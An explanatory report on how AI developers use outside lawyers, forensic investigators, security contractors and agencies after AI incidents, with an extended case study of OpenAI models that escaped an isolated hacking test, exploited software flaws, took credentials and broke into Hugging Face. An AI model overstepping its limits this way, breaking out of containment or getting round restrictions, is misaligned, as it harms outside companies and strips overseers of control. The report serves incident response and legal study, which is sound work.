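# Outside parties in AI incident response: lawyers, forensic investigators, security contractors and government agencies

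## Who handles an AI incident, and where do outsiders come in?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system or its developer's computer systems cause harm, nearly cause harm or are broken into. Incident response means containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer leads the response with its own engineers, lawyers and security staff, and often brings in outsiders: a law firm, investigators who look for the cause, security contractors who check for an intruder and, in serious cases, government agencies. Most of the practice comes from cybersecurity, and developers are still adapting it to systems that can do damage without a break-in.

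"AI incident" has no widely accepted definition, according to a July 2025 guide from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, quoted in *Responding to AI Incidents* (Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll, 2026). That paper compares two official definitions. The OECD's covers harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights that results from the development, use or malfunction of AI. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower and covers only death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the law on fundamental rights. Neither covers near misses, but the definition in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) does, because it includes "potential harm". *Responding to AI Incidents* points out that the label a company puts on an event determines which staff respond, which plan they follow and whether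 the company has a duty to notify anyone.

### Four kinds of incident

Some AI incidents are intrusions into the developer's own systems. OpenAI disclosed one in May 2026, after malicious code in TanStack npm, a common open-source library, reached two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories, and the company found no evidence that they had reached user data. OpenAI isolated the affected systems, replaced credentials and began replacing the certificates used to verify its apps. It also hired an outside forensics firm, which it did not name.

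A breach at a supplier is different because the evidence is on the supplier's machines. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, which provided web analytics to OpenAI, including names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI users. Mixpanel noticed the attack on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI published its notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the next day. The company reported dropping Mixpanel and reviewing its other vendors, and did not mention hiring an outside investigator.

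Customers can also misuse a model that is working as intended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including what Reuters described as a suspected Russia-linked cyber espionage campaign. An in-house team handles these cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company detects the activity, investigates it, attributes it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and strengthens its defenses. Outsiders mainly receive intelligence, which Anthropic shares with authorities and other companies where it thinks this appropriate.

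The remaining kind of incident is a model acting against the limits its developer set. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21. Hugging Face was an affected third party, meaning an outside company whose systems the incident affected. Its own staff had already stopped the activity and begun reconstructing it when OpenAI's teams contacted them.

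US government scientists use broader categories. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency: attacks on AI, and harm from AI's misuse or malfunction. The TanStack intrusion fits under attacks, and the espionage campaign under misuse. The July incident is harder to place. It was a malfunction for OpenAI but an ordinary break-in for Hugging Face, with stolen credentials and an intruder in the production systems. OpenAI conceded in its later technical report that such behavior does "not always fit neatly" into the usual safety or security categories.

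It is hard to say how often AI incidents involve an attacker. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which were unintentional. But those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before chatbots and AI agents were widely used, so the figure is a poor guide to what share are unintentional today.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and outsiders play a different part in each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes them most clearly. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 12, 2026) compares the three on four points.

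| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
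| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing does not require a triggering event. A developer might brief an agency on a worrying capability, or tell a competitor about a new way of getting around safeguards. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, usually required by a law, regulation or agreement. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and minor anomalies to voluntary sharing, because it thinks a broad duty to report would make serious cases harder to spot and companies wary of sharing information. Slides of the same title, which the Forum presented at a NIST workshop two days after the brief, differ from it on one entry, listing the direction of incident response as two-way or many-way.

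That small discrepancy reflects the lack of a fixed route for facts that must pass between the developer, the companies it has harmed, the experts it has hired and sometimes the state. A government agency may appear in all three columns, as a partner in a voluntary briefing, the recipient of a mandatory report and a participant in the response. The Forum also warns that receiving reports does not give an institution the capacity to act on them.

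### The stages of a response

Security teams have long followed a standard sequence, which IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, divides into six stages: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. NIST's older four-phase cycle covers much the same steps. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) endorses that cycle for AI systems but cautions that causes are harder to trace and that the measures within each phase will change. Once something has gone wrong, responders detect, assess, contain and investigate it, then recover and learn from it.

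Leadership of each stage is less standard. The Forum assigns the whole response to the developer's technical, legal and security teams without dividing it further. After July, OpenAI was still working out which teams must join a response to a misbehaving model and who may order a pause. Still, the skills and access each stage requires suggest a division of labor.

Security staff who watch for alerts do most of the detection, but there are many signs of an AI failure that they do not usually watch for. A post on Microsoft's security blog lists odd patterns in a model's output, surges of user complaints and unexpected behavior after an update. Many organizations do not yet monitor for these signs and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. In the July case, an alert from an OpenAI security tool led to the discovery on July 19, six days after the activity at Hugging Face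 had ended.

On-call responders then make the first assessment of what is happening and how serious it is. Under most companies' plans, they also assign a severity level at this point, which determines who else joins. They can misjudge an incident when they know networks better than AI models. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a run of the same hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that recognizing such behavior can require alignment and safety specialists as well as security staff.

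Security and infrastructure engineers handle containment with the team that owns the system, because that team has to deal with the consequences of switching it off. Microsoft advises putting one person in command, not necessarily the top technical expert, and making it the first priority to stop the harm while the investigation runs in parallel. The options for containing an AI system are awkward. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists some in an abstract for the May workshop, collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026): stopping an AI agent halfway through a task, returning to an earlier version of the model, or cutting off a store of documents that other systems depend on. Brennen recommends writing a short-term containment plan before a system goes into use, because finding the cause can take weeks.

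In the investigation, security staff use logs to establish what happened on which machines, while machine-learning or alignment researchers try to explain the model's behavior. A conventional software fault usually comes from a defect that someone can find and reproduce, but a model may respond differently to the same input on another day. Its behavior can also result from a combination of training data, later adjustments and the user's context. Microsoft therefore tells responders to expect several contributing factors and not to stall while looking for a single cause. It adds that privacy protections such as minimal logging, though sensible in ordinary operation, leave investigators with less evidence.

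Machine-learning engineers lead the recovery, and Saul observes that they may never have taken part in an incident response before. In Microsoft's three-step repair process, responders block the known bad inputs within the first hour, widen the protections over the next day, and then take as long as they need to correct the model or its filters. They monitor the system after each step, because one successful test proves little when a system's output varies.

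Management is responsible for learning from an incident. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the July investigation and the planned fixes. Lawyers and communications staff work with the technical teams from early on, because what a company tells users and regulators in the first days may later bind it.

### The four outside roles

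The Forum names four kinds of outsiders who may join the internal teams. They are easiest to tell apart by the question each one answers.

Outside counsel is a law firm that the developer hires, separate from its own legal staff. The firm works out what the developer is liable for and whom the developer must tell.

A root-cause investigator establishes why an incident happened, including why a model behaved as it did. The Forum calls these investigators "forensic and technical consultants assisting with root-cause analysis". After the July incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess the models' behavior. Their analysis was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

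A security contractor examines computer systems for signs of intrusion, work known as digital forensics and incident response. The Forum asks it to find out whether an incident involves adversarial exploitation, meaning that an attacker deliberately used a weakness, as opposed to an accident or a model acting on its own. In the July case, OpenAI already believed that its own models were the intruder. It asked CrowdStrike, a large security company, to check its account of what the models had done on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's, and of the effects on others.

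Government agencies get involved in serious cases, either to enforce requirements or to offer support. The Forum mentions only the requirements, describing agencies as bodies with which a developer coordinates under reporting rules. In the United States, government support is still being developed. According to Raunak and Cihon, the federal AI Action Plan directs NIST to help bring AI into the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams.

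### Why developers hire outsiders

The Forum does not explain why a company with thousands of engineers would need these outsiders, but one reason is that they may have skills the company lacks. James Perry, CrowdStrike's head of incident response, argues in a workshop abstract that traditional methods were not designed for AI systems, whose activity is short-lived and often goes unlogged. Bruder and colleagues add that investigators may struggle to reproduce a fault or to tell an attack from an unexpected output, and they advise companies to have access to forensic expertise. Perry, like Bruder and Lilley, who are partners at the law firm Mayer Brown, and Driscoll, who works for the consultancy FTI, has a commercial interest in companies hiring outside help. Microsoft and the Japan AI Safety Institute have less to gain from such hiring, and they describe the same difficulties with tracing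 causes.

Long incidents also wear people out. Microsoft warns that exhaustion degrades judgment and that AI cases can repeatedly expose responders to disturbing material. Outside staff make shifts and handovers possible and free the developer's engineers to return to the repair. Lawyers also bring privilege, which other contractors can't provide on their own and which lets clients withhold confidential communications with their lawyers.

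Outsiders can also make an investigation more credible, because a developer that investigates itself holds the best evidence and has the most to lose from it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an August 2026 proposal for how such a response should run, includes the rule that "Verification cannot be self-certification". The argument is strongest for questions of judgment, such as whether a model really evaded its monitors or only appeared to. Developers seem to find it persuasive, since OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood Research would publish their own findings. But an outsider whom the developer chooses and supplies with evidence offers less assurance than the word "independent" implies.

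Legal duties can also lead developers to seek outside help, though less directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must include a root-cause analysis when they report a serious incident. The first report is due within days. This duty doesn't require a developer to hire an outside investigator, but a company without the right specialists may in effect have to.

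Such deadlines leave little time to choose a firm, negotiate a contract and arrange access to sensitive systems, so the Forum advises developers to write response plans, rehearse how staff escalate a problem and form relationships with outside parties before an incident. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers.

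The advice is sensible, but the Forum offers no data on how much difference preparation makes, and it speaks for large developers. Its members have legal departments and security teams that an outside firm can work with. They would also benefit from the narrow definitions and relaxed timelines that the same brief recommends for mandatory reporting. A small developer may have no forensic staff, so the firm it calls in could end up running most of the response.

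## Who was called in after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, mostly between July 11 and July 13, 2026. Hugging Face had been investigating for days before either company realized that OpenAI's models were responsible. Both companies have since published dated accounts, so it is fairly clear when most of the outsiders arrived relative to one another. The outsiders' findings are much less clear, because only METR and Redwood Research published a report of their own.

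### From the first notice to OpenAI's disclosure

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company said it had turned to "outside cybersecurity forensic specialists", whom it did not name, and to law enforcement agencies. It described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered them. The intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, but it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

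Hugging Face made those decisions five days before the public learned who was responsible. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, a commentary for law firms, points out that a victim in this position may have to notify others without knowing whether the attacker was a criminal group, a state or a laboratory running a test.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. According to OpenAI, it asked whether the breach had affected any of its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under July 16, but OpenAI's technical report specifically dates it to July 17.

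OpenAI's own response began at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research systems. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the test runs. They had no reason yet to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and further matches in the two companies' evidence pointed to a single incident.

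The next day, OpenAI published a post disclosing its models' involvement, with a friendly statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. OpenAI promised a joint forensic investigation and said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the post's original text did not mention outside advisers.

### From disclosure to the August reports

AI executives pressed OpenAI for more detail. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported a new statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was conducting its review "along with external advisors" and would publish a technical report, but gave no date. Delangue went further the next day. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had met OpenAI executives and asked for several remedies, including $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and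 the release of details for others to study.

OpenAI was still containing the incident during this period. A family of research models was behind most of the activity, and by July 23 OpenAI had shut down the known workloads that used them and locked down the models' weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

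Hugging Face published its detailed technical timeline on July 27, and OpenAI updated its own post on July 28. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's seven bullet points. OpenAI's update did show that the incident had affected more parties than previously known. The company disclosed that its models had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a tool for supplying software packages, and had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it had told Artifactory's maker and would continue to notify the owners of the services directly.

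In a further update on July 29, OpenAI named CrowdStrike as one of the external advisers it had been working with "since the early days of the incident response". It also said that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behavior. On August 5, OpenAI staff presented a reconstruction of the incident at the Black Hat security conference.

OpenAI published its full account on August 26, in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day, without having seen OpenAI's report.

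### The roster

The table separates the outsiders who were called in from the companies that the incident drew in, and from the board committee, which is part of OpenAI's governance.

| Party | Status | When it came in | Who engaged it | Task | Own publication by August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside counsel (unnamed) | Adviser to OpenAI | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Not described | None known |
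| CrowdStrike | Adviser to OpenAI | "Early days" of the response | "Retained to assist counsel" | Check OpenAI's findings and suggest improvements | None known |
| METR and Redwood Research | Outside investigators | July 29 | OpenAI | Assess the models' behavior | Joint report, August 26 |
| Forensic specialists (unnamed) | Adviser to Hugging Face | By July 16 | Hugging Face | Investigate the intrusion and review security policies | None known |
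| Law enforcement | Government | By July 16 | Hugging Face reported the incident | Not disclosed | None known |
| Hugging Face | Affected third party | Detected the intrusion itself | No one | Contain and reconstruct the intrusion | Notice, July 16; technical timeline, July 27 |
| JFrog | Affected third party | July 6, over an earlier flaw | OpenAI notified it | Fix flaws in Artifactory | Blog post, July 27 |
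| Modal | Affected third party | By July 28 | No one | Establish whether its platform was compromised | Public statement |
| Safety and Security Committee | Internal oversight | By July 21 | Standing committee | Oversee OpenAI's review | None known |

### The advisers

OpenAI's account of the response calls its outside lawyers and the experts who assisted them "key partners", but does not name the law firm, give the date it was hired or describe its work. The lawyers were presumably involved early, since CrowdStrike, whose formal role was to assist them, was working from the early days.

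OpenAI describes CrowdStrike's role in two ways. In the introduction to the technical report, OpenAI says it engaged "external advisors, including CrowdStrike", while in the section on the response it refers to experts "retained to assist counsel, including CrowdStrike". Both can be true if the company paid and the lawyers gave the instructions. The second description matters more because work done for lawyers may be privileged. The word "including" in both phrases suggests that OpenAI used other experts it has not named.

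OpenAI's staff led the reconstruction. CrowdStrike checked their key findings and helped identify changes to technology, policies and procedures that could reduce the risk of another incident. OpenAI has not said which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether the firm disputed any.

METR and Redwood Research became involved later, under an agreement made directly with OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the agreement to July 29, ten days after the internal alert. METR had published its ideas for such investigations the day before. OpenAI describes the work as an independent review that it "facilitated", separately from the experts assisting its lawyers.

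Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under a contract with METR. They had seven questions to answer about the models' behavior and what might explain it. The plan was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and write a joint blog post. They made three visits instead, on July 29–31, August 5–6 and August 15–16, because the records they first received were incomplete. The blog post grew into a full-length report. They exchanged drafts with OpenAI until August 24, when OpenAI returned its last redactions and edits.

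The investigators arrived after OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, even by its own researchers, so they could study records of what the model had done but could not question it or run new tests on it. Containing the model was a reasonable justification for this limit, but a developer that wants outsiders to test a misbehaving model would have to arrange a safe way to do so before shutting it down.

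Less is publicly known about the forensic specialists Hugging Face hired than about any of the other advisers. Hugging Face mentioned them in a single sentence, and in its notice it mostly credited its own staff and AI tools for the analysis. Only slightly more is known about law enforcement's involvement. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had informed the FBI, but Forlini could not establish when, and the FBI declined to comment.

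### The affected companies

Hugging Face did its early reconstruction of the intrusion largely with AI. Its staff used models to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, build a timeline, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. After the disclosure, OpenAI accepted Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber program and began helping its staff use OpenAI's models for defense.

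Hugging Face's customers appear to have suffered limited damage. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the intruder reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the cybersecurity tests. The damage to Hugging Face itself was greater. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its models obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

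OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical timeline, so the two companies' later accounts are not fully independent. The July 16 notice is a better check on OpenAI's version, because Hugging Face wrote it before learning whose models were responsible.

JFrog was involved as the supplier of Artifactory. OpenAI ran its own copy of the software, separate from JFrog's cloud service, and the models exploited flaws in that copy. OpenAI had reported one flaw to JFrog on July 6, after an earlier problem, and reported others after the July incident. The two companies then reproduced the flaws and tested the repairs together. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that the company released a fix for all its customers. Cloud customers were already protected, but those running their own copies had to install an update.

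JFrog presents its part as a success, writing that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but it does not say which event it means. The speed mattered, but OpenAI's report shows that the models got around the restrictions again on July 8, two days after the first report to JFrog, by exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw.

Modal, a cloud computing company, became involved through one of its customers. The customer had put an application on the open internet that let anyone run code without logging in, and the models used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. After Hugging Face named Modal in its timeline, Modal's technology chief told reporters that the company's own platform was intact, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), and Modal repeated in a public statement that no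 other customer's work had been affected. Hugging Face amended its post on July 29 to make the same point, and OpenAI later did so in its report.

Modal's case shows why an affected company may need to join the response even when it has little to repair. Early reports had already described Modal as a second victim, and only Modal could speak with authority about its platform.

OpenAI calls another service "Organization 1" and has not identified it. The models used an account there to store files, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had harmed the service beyond that. OpenAI had the files preserved before removing the public copies, which is how its responders found the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI disclosed four accounts on July 28. For two of them, it has said only that the models read data on those services and did not use the accounts to attack Hugging Face.

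### What the public record leaves out

As of the August 26 publications, OpenAI had not named its law firm, and CrowdStrike had not published a report. Hugging Face had not named its forensic specialists, and neither company had said when it hired its security experts.

OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt given to the models and is notably less technical than Hugging Face's account, which includes lines of code and evidence from the company's systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Leaving out some of this detail may be sensible, since a full description could help other attackers.

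OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded OpenAI's investigation process, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. CrowdStrike was better placed to examine some of these, but the public has only OpenAI's statement that CrowdStrike validated the key findings. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own systems, but not how OpenAI made decisions. The only detailed account that could show whether OpenAI called in the right people, and soon enough, comes from OpenAI itself.

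## What does outside counsel do, and can it keep findings secret?

OpenAI has not described what its outside lawyers did after the July incident. Law firms that handle cyber breaches do a fairly standard set of jobs, most of which an AI developer also needs. These firms can usually keep their own advice confidential, but they have much more trouble protecting a technical report on what went wrong, even one they commissioned, and no privilege covers the underlying facts.

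### Counsel's tasks

Counsel's most urgent job is to preserve evidence. In the United States, a company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, so its lawyers send staff a "legal hold", an instruction to suspend routine deletion. After an AI incident, the hold has to cover more than server logs. Alston & Bird's *How AI Is Changing the Incident Response Landscape* (2026), an advisory for company lawyers, lists prompt logs, model outputs and reasoning steps as evidence that traditional forensic work does not capture. The hold should also cover the exact version of the model, because investigators may want to give it the same input again.

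Counsel then works out whom the company must notify. Gold (2026), a partner at a Los Angeles law firm, argues in *A new day has dawned* that this is harder when an attack targets a model, because breach-notification laws generally apply when someone acquires personal data, such as Social Security numbers, without authorization. An attacker who tampers with a model or copies its weights may touch no such data. Gold gives the example of a corrupted credit-scoring model that misjudges one demographic group, which does real harm even though nobody has acquired a record. Notifying too widely can cause alarm and lawsuits, but a company that stays quiet risks a penalty if the incident comes out later. Bruder and colleagues point out that contracts can add further duties.

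Counsel also hires the technical experts. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that almost every lawyer interviewed advised clients to hire a security firm through a three-way contract that the law firm also signs. The lawyers typically help choose the security firm and define what it will examine. CrowdStrike reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020, so hiring CrowdStrike to assist OpenAI's lawyers followed common practice. For AI incidents, Gold recommends keeping machine-learning experts on retainer alongside traditional forensic specialists.

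The lawyers usually interview the employees involved. After an AI incident, these might include the researchers who trained the model and the responder who decided not to stop a test. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that a company's privilege can cover what ordinary employees, not just executives, tell its lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, which can later give it up, so lawyers normally begin each interview by warning the employee that they represent only the company.

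Public statements go through counsel because plaintiffs can quote them and early theories are often wrong. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who learned that attackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately assumed they had got in that way. Timestamps later showed that the break-in happened before the computer was compromised. Publicity about the investigators can also weaken a claim to confidentiality. Dominion Dental, an insurer, had used its hiring of the security firm Mandiant to reassure customers, and the court in a 2019 case counted this against the company. Most courts have not mentioned this factor, but OpenAI's public statements about CrowdStrike's work would give a plaintiff a similar argument.

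Finally, counsel deals with the insurers and government agencies that want information. Most of the lawyers interviewed were willing to brief law enforcement orally, and several said the FBI understood why they would not hand over documents. One lawyer always complied with Securities and Exchange Commission requests, because clients had to deal with the agency on other matters. But many saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they considered either too short of staff to prosecute or likely to punish a company however much it cooperated. An AI developer may therefore give different agencies quite different amounts of information about the same incident.

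### Insurers and the breach coach

Many companies find their outside lawyer through an insurer. A cyber insurance policy usually includes an incident hotline, which a law firm typically answers, according to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). The lawyer, called a breach coach, recommends technical firms from the insurer's panel, a list of firms whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. In many cases the lawyer hires the forensic firm on the victim's behalf and monitors its daily work. The insurer saves money because panel firms commonly charge about 30% less than their market rate, and it also hopes to pay for fewer lawsuits.

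*Incident Response as a Lawyers' Service* (Woods and Böhme, 2022) studies this arrangement. According to an abstract for a talk about the paper, posted on talks.cam, law firms handled at least 4,000 incidents this way in 2018. In slides for *Lessons Lost*, Böhme compares this hotline sequence with the conventional one, in which a company plans before an incident and finishes by learning from it. In the hotline sequence, the company hires its responders after detecting the incident, and the last stage is litigation.

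A few firms get much of this work. Woods and colleagues collected the panels of 24 cyber insurers in 2020 and again in 2022. By 2022, the law firm Mullen Coughlin was on 20 of them and CrowdStrike was on 13. Forensic firms that depend on referrals from lawyers have good reason to please them. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that the breach coach was "the most important client", ahead of the breached company.

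Two participants in a workshop where the researchers checked their findings defended panels. One argued that it was a huge benefit for firms to have already worked together at agreed rates, because nobody had to negotiate contracts during a crisis. The other thought good customer service mattered more in most claims than an elite technical team. Both points make sense for a routine ransomware case, but they are less persuasive for an unusual incident at a leading AI developer, where the technical question may be new. Such a developer would probably hire an elite firm instead of a panel lawyer anyway. Some lawyers in the interviews charged $300 to $500 an hour, while partners at elite firms charged about $1,500, which is usually too much for panels.

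AI insurance could copy much of this system. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect lawyers, public relations firms and claims staff to recognize most of the consequences of an AI failure, such as a defamation suit or a leak of customer data. They recommend that insurers also set up panels of AI specialists, because a breach coach cannot diagnose a misbehaving AI agent or return it to a safe state. Few firms can do this yet. Claims staff would also need technical help to decide whether a fault came from the underlying model or from the product another company built on it, since a policy might cover only one.

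The AI insurance market is young. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, and colleagues write that most of the risk from AI agents still falls under older policies that don't mention it or account for it in their premiums, and that some insurers have begun to exclude it. They doubt that ordinary insurers could provide most of the cover for a catastrophe involving a frontier model, and suggest that developers might have to insure one another. For now, the breach coach is more relevant to a small company using AI agents than to OpenAI.

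### What US law protects

Two legal protections can keep documents out of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant records. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect litigation.

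Privilege can still apply when an expert joins the conversation between a lawyer and a client, and it would be of little use in technical cases otherwise. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which concerned an accountant who worked for a tax law firm, a federal appeals court reasoned that a lawyer may need an accountant to understand a client's complicated tax story, much as a lawyer may need an interpreter to understand a client who speaks another language. The accountant's presence therefore does not end the privilege, as long as the client is seeking the lawyer's advice rather than the accountant's.

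The Kovel rule fits some AI investigators better than others. A machine-learning expert who explains a model's transcripts to help a lawyer judge whether the developer was negligent is acting like the accountant in Kovel. An expert who tells the developer how to retrain the model is giving technical advice that the developer would need whether or not anyone sued.

To decide whether a document is protected as work product, many courts apply some version of a two-part test: whether it was created because of expected litigation, and whether it would have existed in much the same form without that prospect. Forensic reports often fail the second part, because a company would want to know how an intruder got in even if it expected no lawsuit. Some federal courts also ask whether litigation was the "driving force" behind the document, while others don't require it to be the main motive. For attorney-client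 privilege, many courts require legal advice to be the communication's predominant purpose.

Even a successful claim of privilege or work-product protection does not keep the underlying facts secret. A developer's transcripts and server logs existed before the lawyers arrived, so sending them to a law firm does not make them privileged. Alston & Bird's advice to structure an investigation so that privilege covers "AI-related forensic evidence" can therefore work for an expert's analysis of a transcript, but probably not for the transcript itself. Opponents can also obtain work product if they show a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. They rarely succeed when their own expert can examine the logs. AI cases could test this exception if a developer has deleted the model that its experts examined.

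A company can also lose protection by sharing a document. Giving privileged material to an outsider can waive the privilege, whereas work product usually loses protection only when it reaches an adversary. Courts disagree about whether disclosure to a regulator or the police waives protection. Congress has made exceptions for some kinds of cybersecurity sharing, including the incident reports that a 2022 law requires from operators of critical infrastructure. When Schwarcz and colleagues reviewed the law in 2023, no court had squarely decided whether a company could show a privileged report to its cyber insurer without losing the privilege.

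A company that claims work-product protection from a certain date concedes that it expected litigation by then. If its staff kept deleting records after that date, it will struggle to explain why.

### Where courts have drawn the line

Target, the retailer, won the best-known early case in 2015. After attackers stole customers' payment card data in 2013, the card industry's rules required an investigation, and Target accepted that the plaintiffs could see the results. A separate team worked for Target's lawyers to help them advise the company. The court protected the second team's work because Target showed that it had a different purpose and that an ordinary investigation had run alongside it.

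In 2017, a court let Experian, a credit bureau, keep the only report on its breach secret. Experian's outside counsel had hired Mandiant after the breach, and Mandiant delivered the report to counsel first. Experian's own response team received only a redacted version. Mandiant had worked for Experian before, but the court considered that a separate job. It concluded that Mandiant would not have written the report in substantially the same form without the expected litigation.

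Capital One did many of the same things and lost in 2020. An intruder had taken data on about 100 million of the bank's customers. The day after discovering the breach, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and a three-way contract put Mandiant under Debevoise's direction. But Mandiant already had an agreement to provide the bank with incident response, and the new contract covered virtually identical services. The bank initially paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses. Mandiant's report went to the board and dozens of technical employees. The court decided that Capital One would have needed essentially the same report even without a lawsuit and ordered the bank to give it to the plaintiffs.

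In a later ruling in the same litigation, the court protected a different root-cause report, by the consultancy PwC, and the way that report was handled helps show what had gone wrong. According to Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege*, most recipients could not print or share it, regulators received copies only where the law required it, and the bank's auditor could read it but not keep a copy.

Clark Hill, a law firm that was itself the victim of a hack, lost in 2021. Its former client Guo Wengui had sued it over the breach. Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, as Target had, and that only the one for its lawyers was at issue. But the court found no evidence that the other contractor had done any work on the incident. The supposedly legal report was the only real account of what had happened, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. It also contained security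 recommendations, which suggested that the firm had wanted the contractor's expertise in cybersecurity more than legal advice. (Clark Hill handles breaches for other companies too, and was on five of the insurers' panels that Woods and colleagues collected.)

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost the same year, largely because its contract described the contractor's job as finding out whether a breach had taken place. The court reasoned that Rutter's could hardly have been preparing for litigation over a breach it did not yet know about, although testimony suggested that it did know. The contractor had also worked alongside the company's IT staff and sent its report and bill straight to the company. The decision is awkward for AI developers, because they may well bring in outside investigators before anyone knows whether a model has harmed someone.

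Companies have had mixed results since then. Marriott protected IBM's work in 2021, even though it included security recommendations, because its lawyers had hired IBM for a narrow problem connected with regulators and expected lawsuits. Samsung had less success in 2024. The court counted against it that the company had been closely involved in its contractor's work and had circulated the analysis widely. Dissent (2025), in the DataBreaches.Net post *Privilege Under Pressure*, relays advice from lawyers at Greenberg Traurig that companies should assume their communications with a forensic firm will not be privileged. The lawyers' own review, also titled *Privilege Under Pressure*, warns that some courts now question even messages between client and counsel if the forensic firm is copied in.

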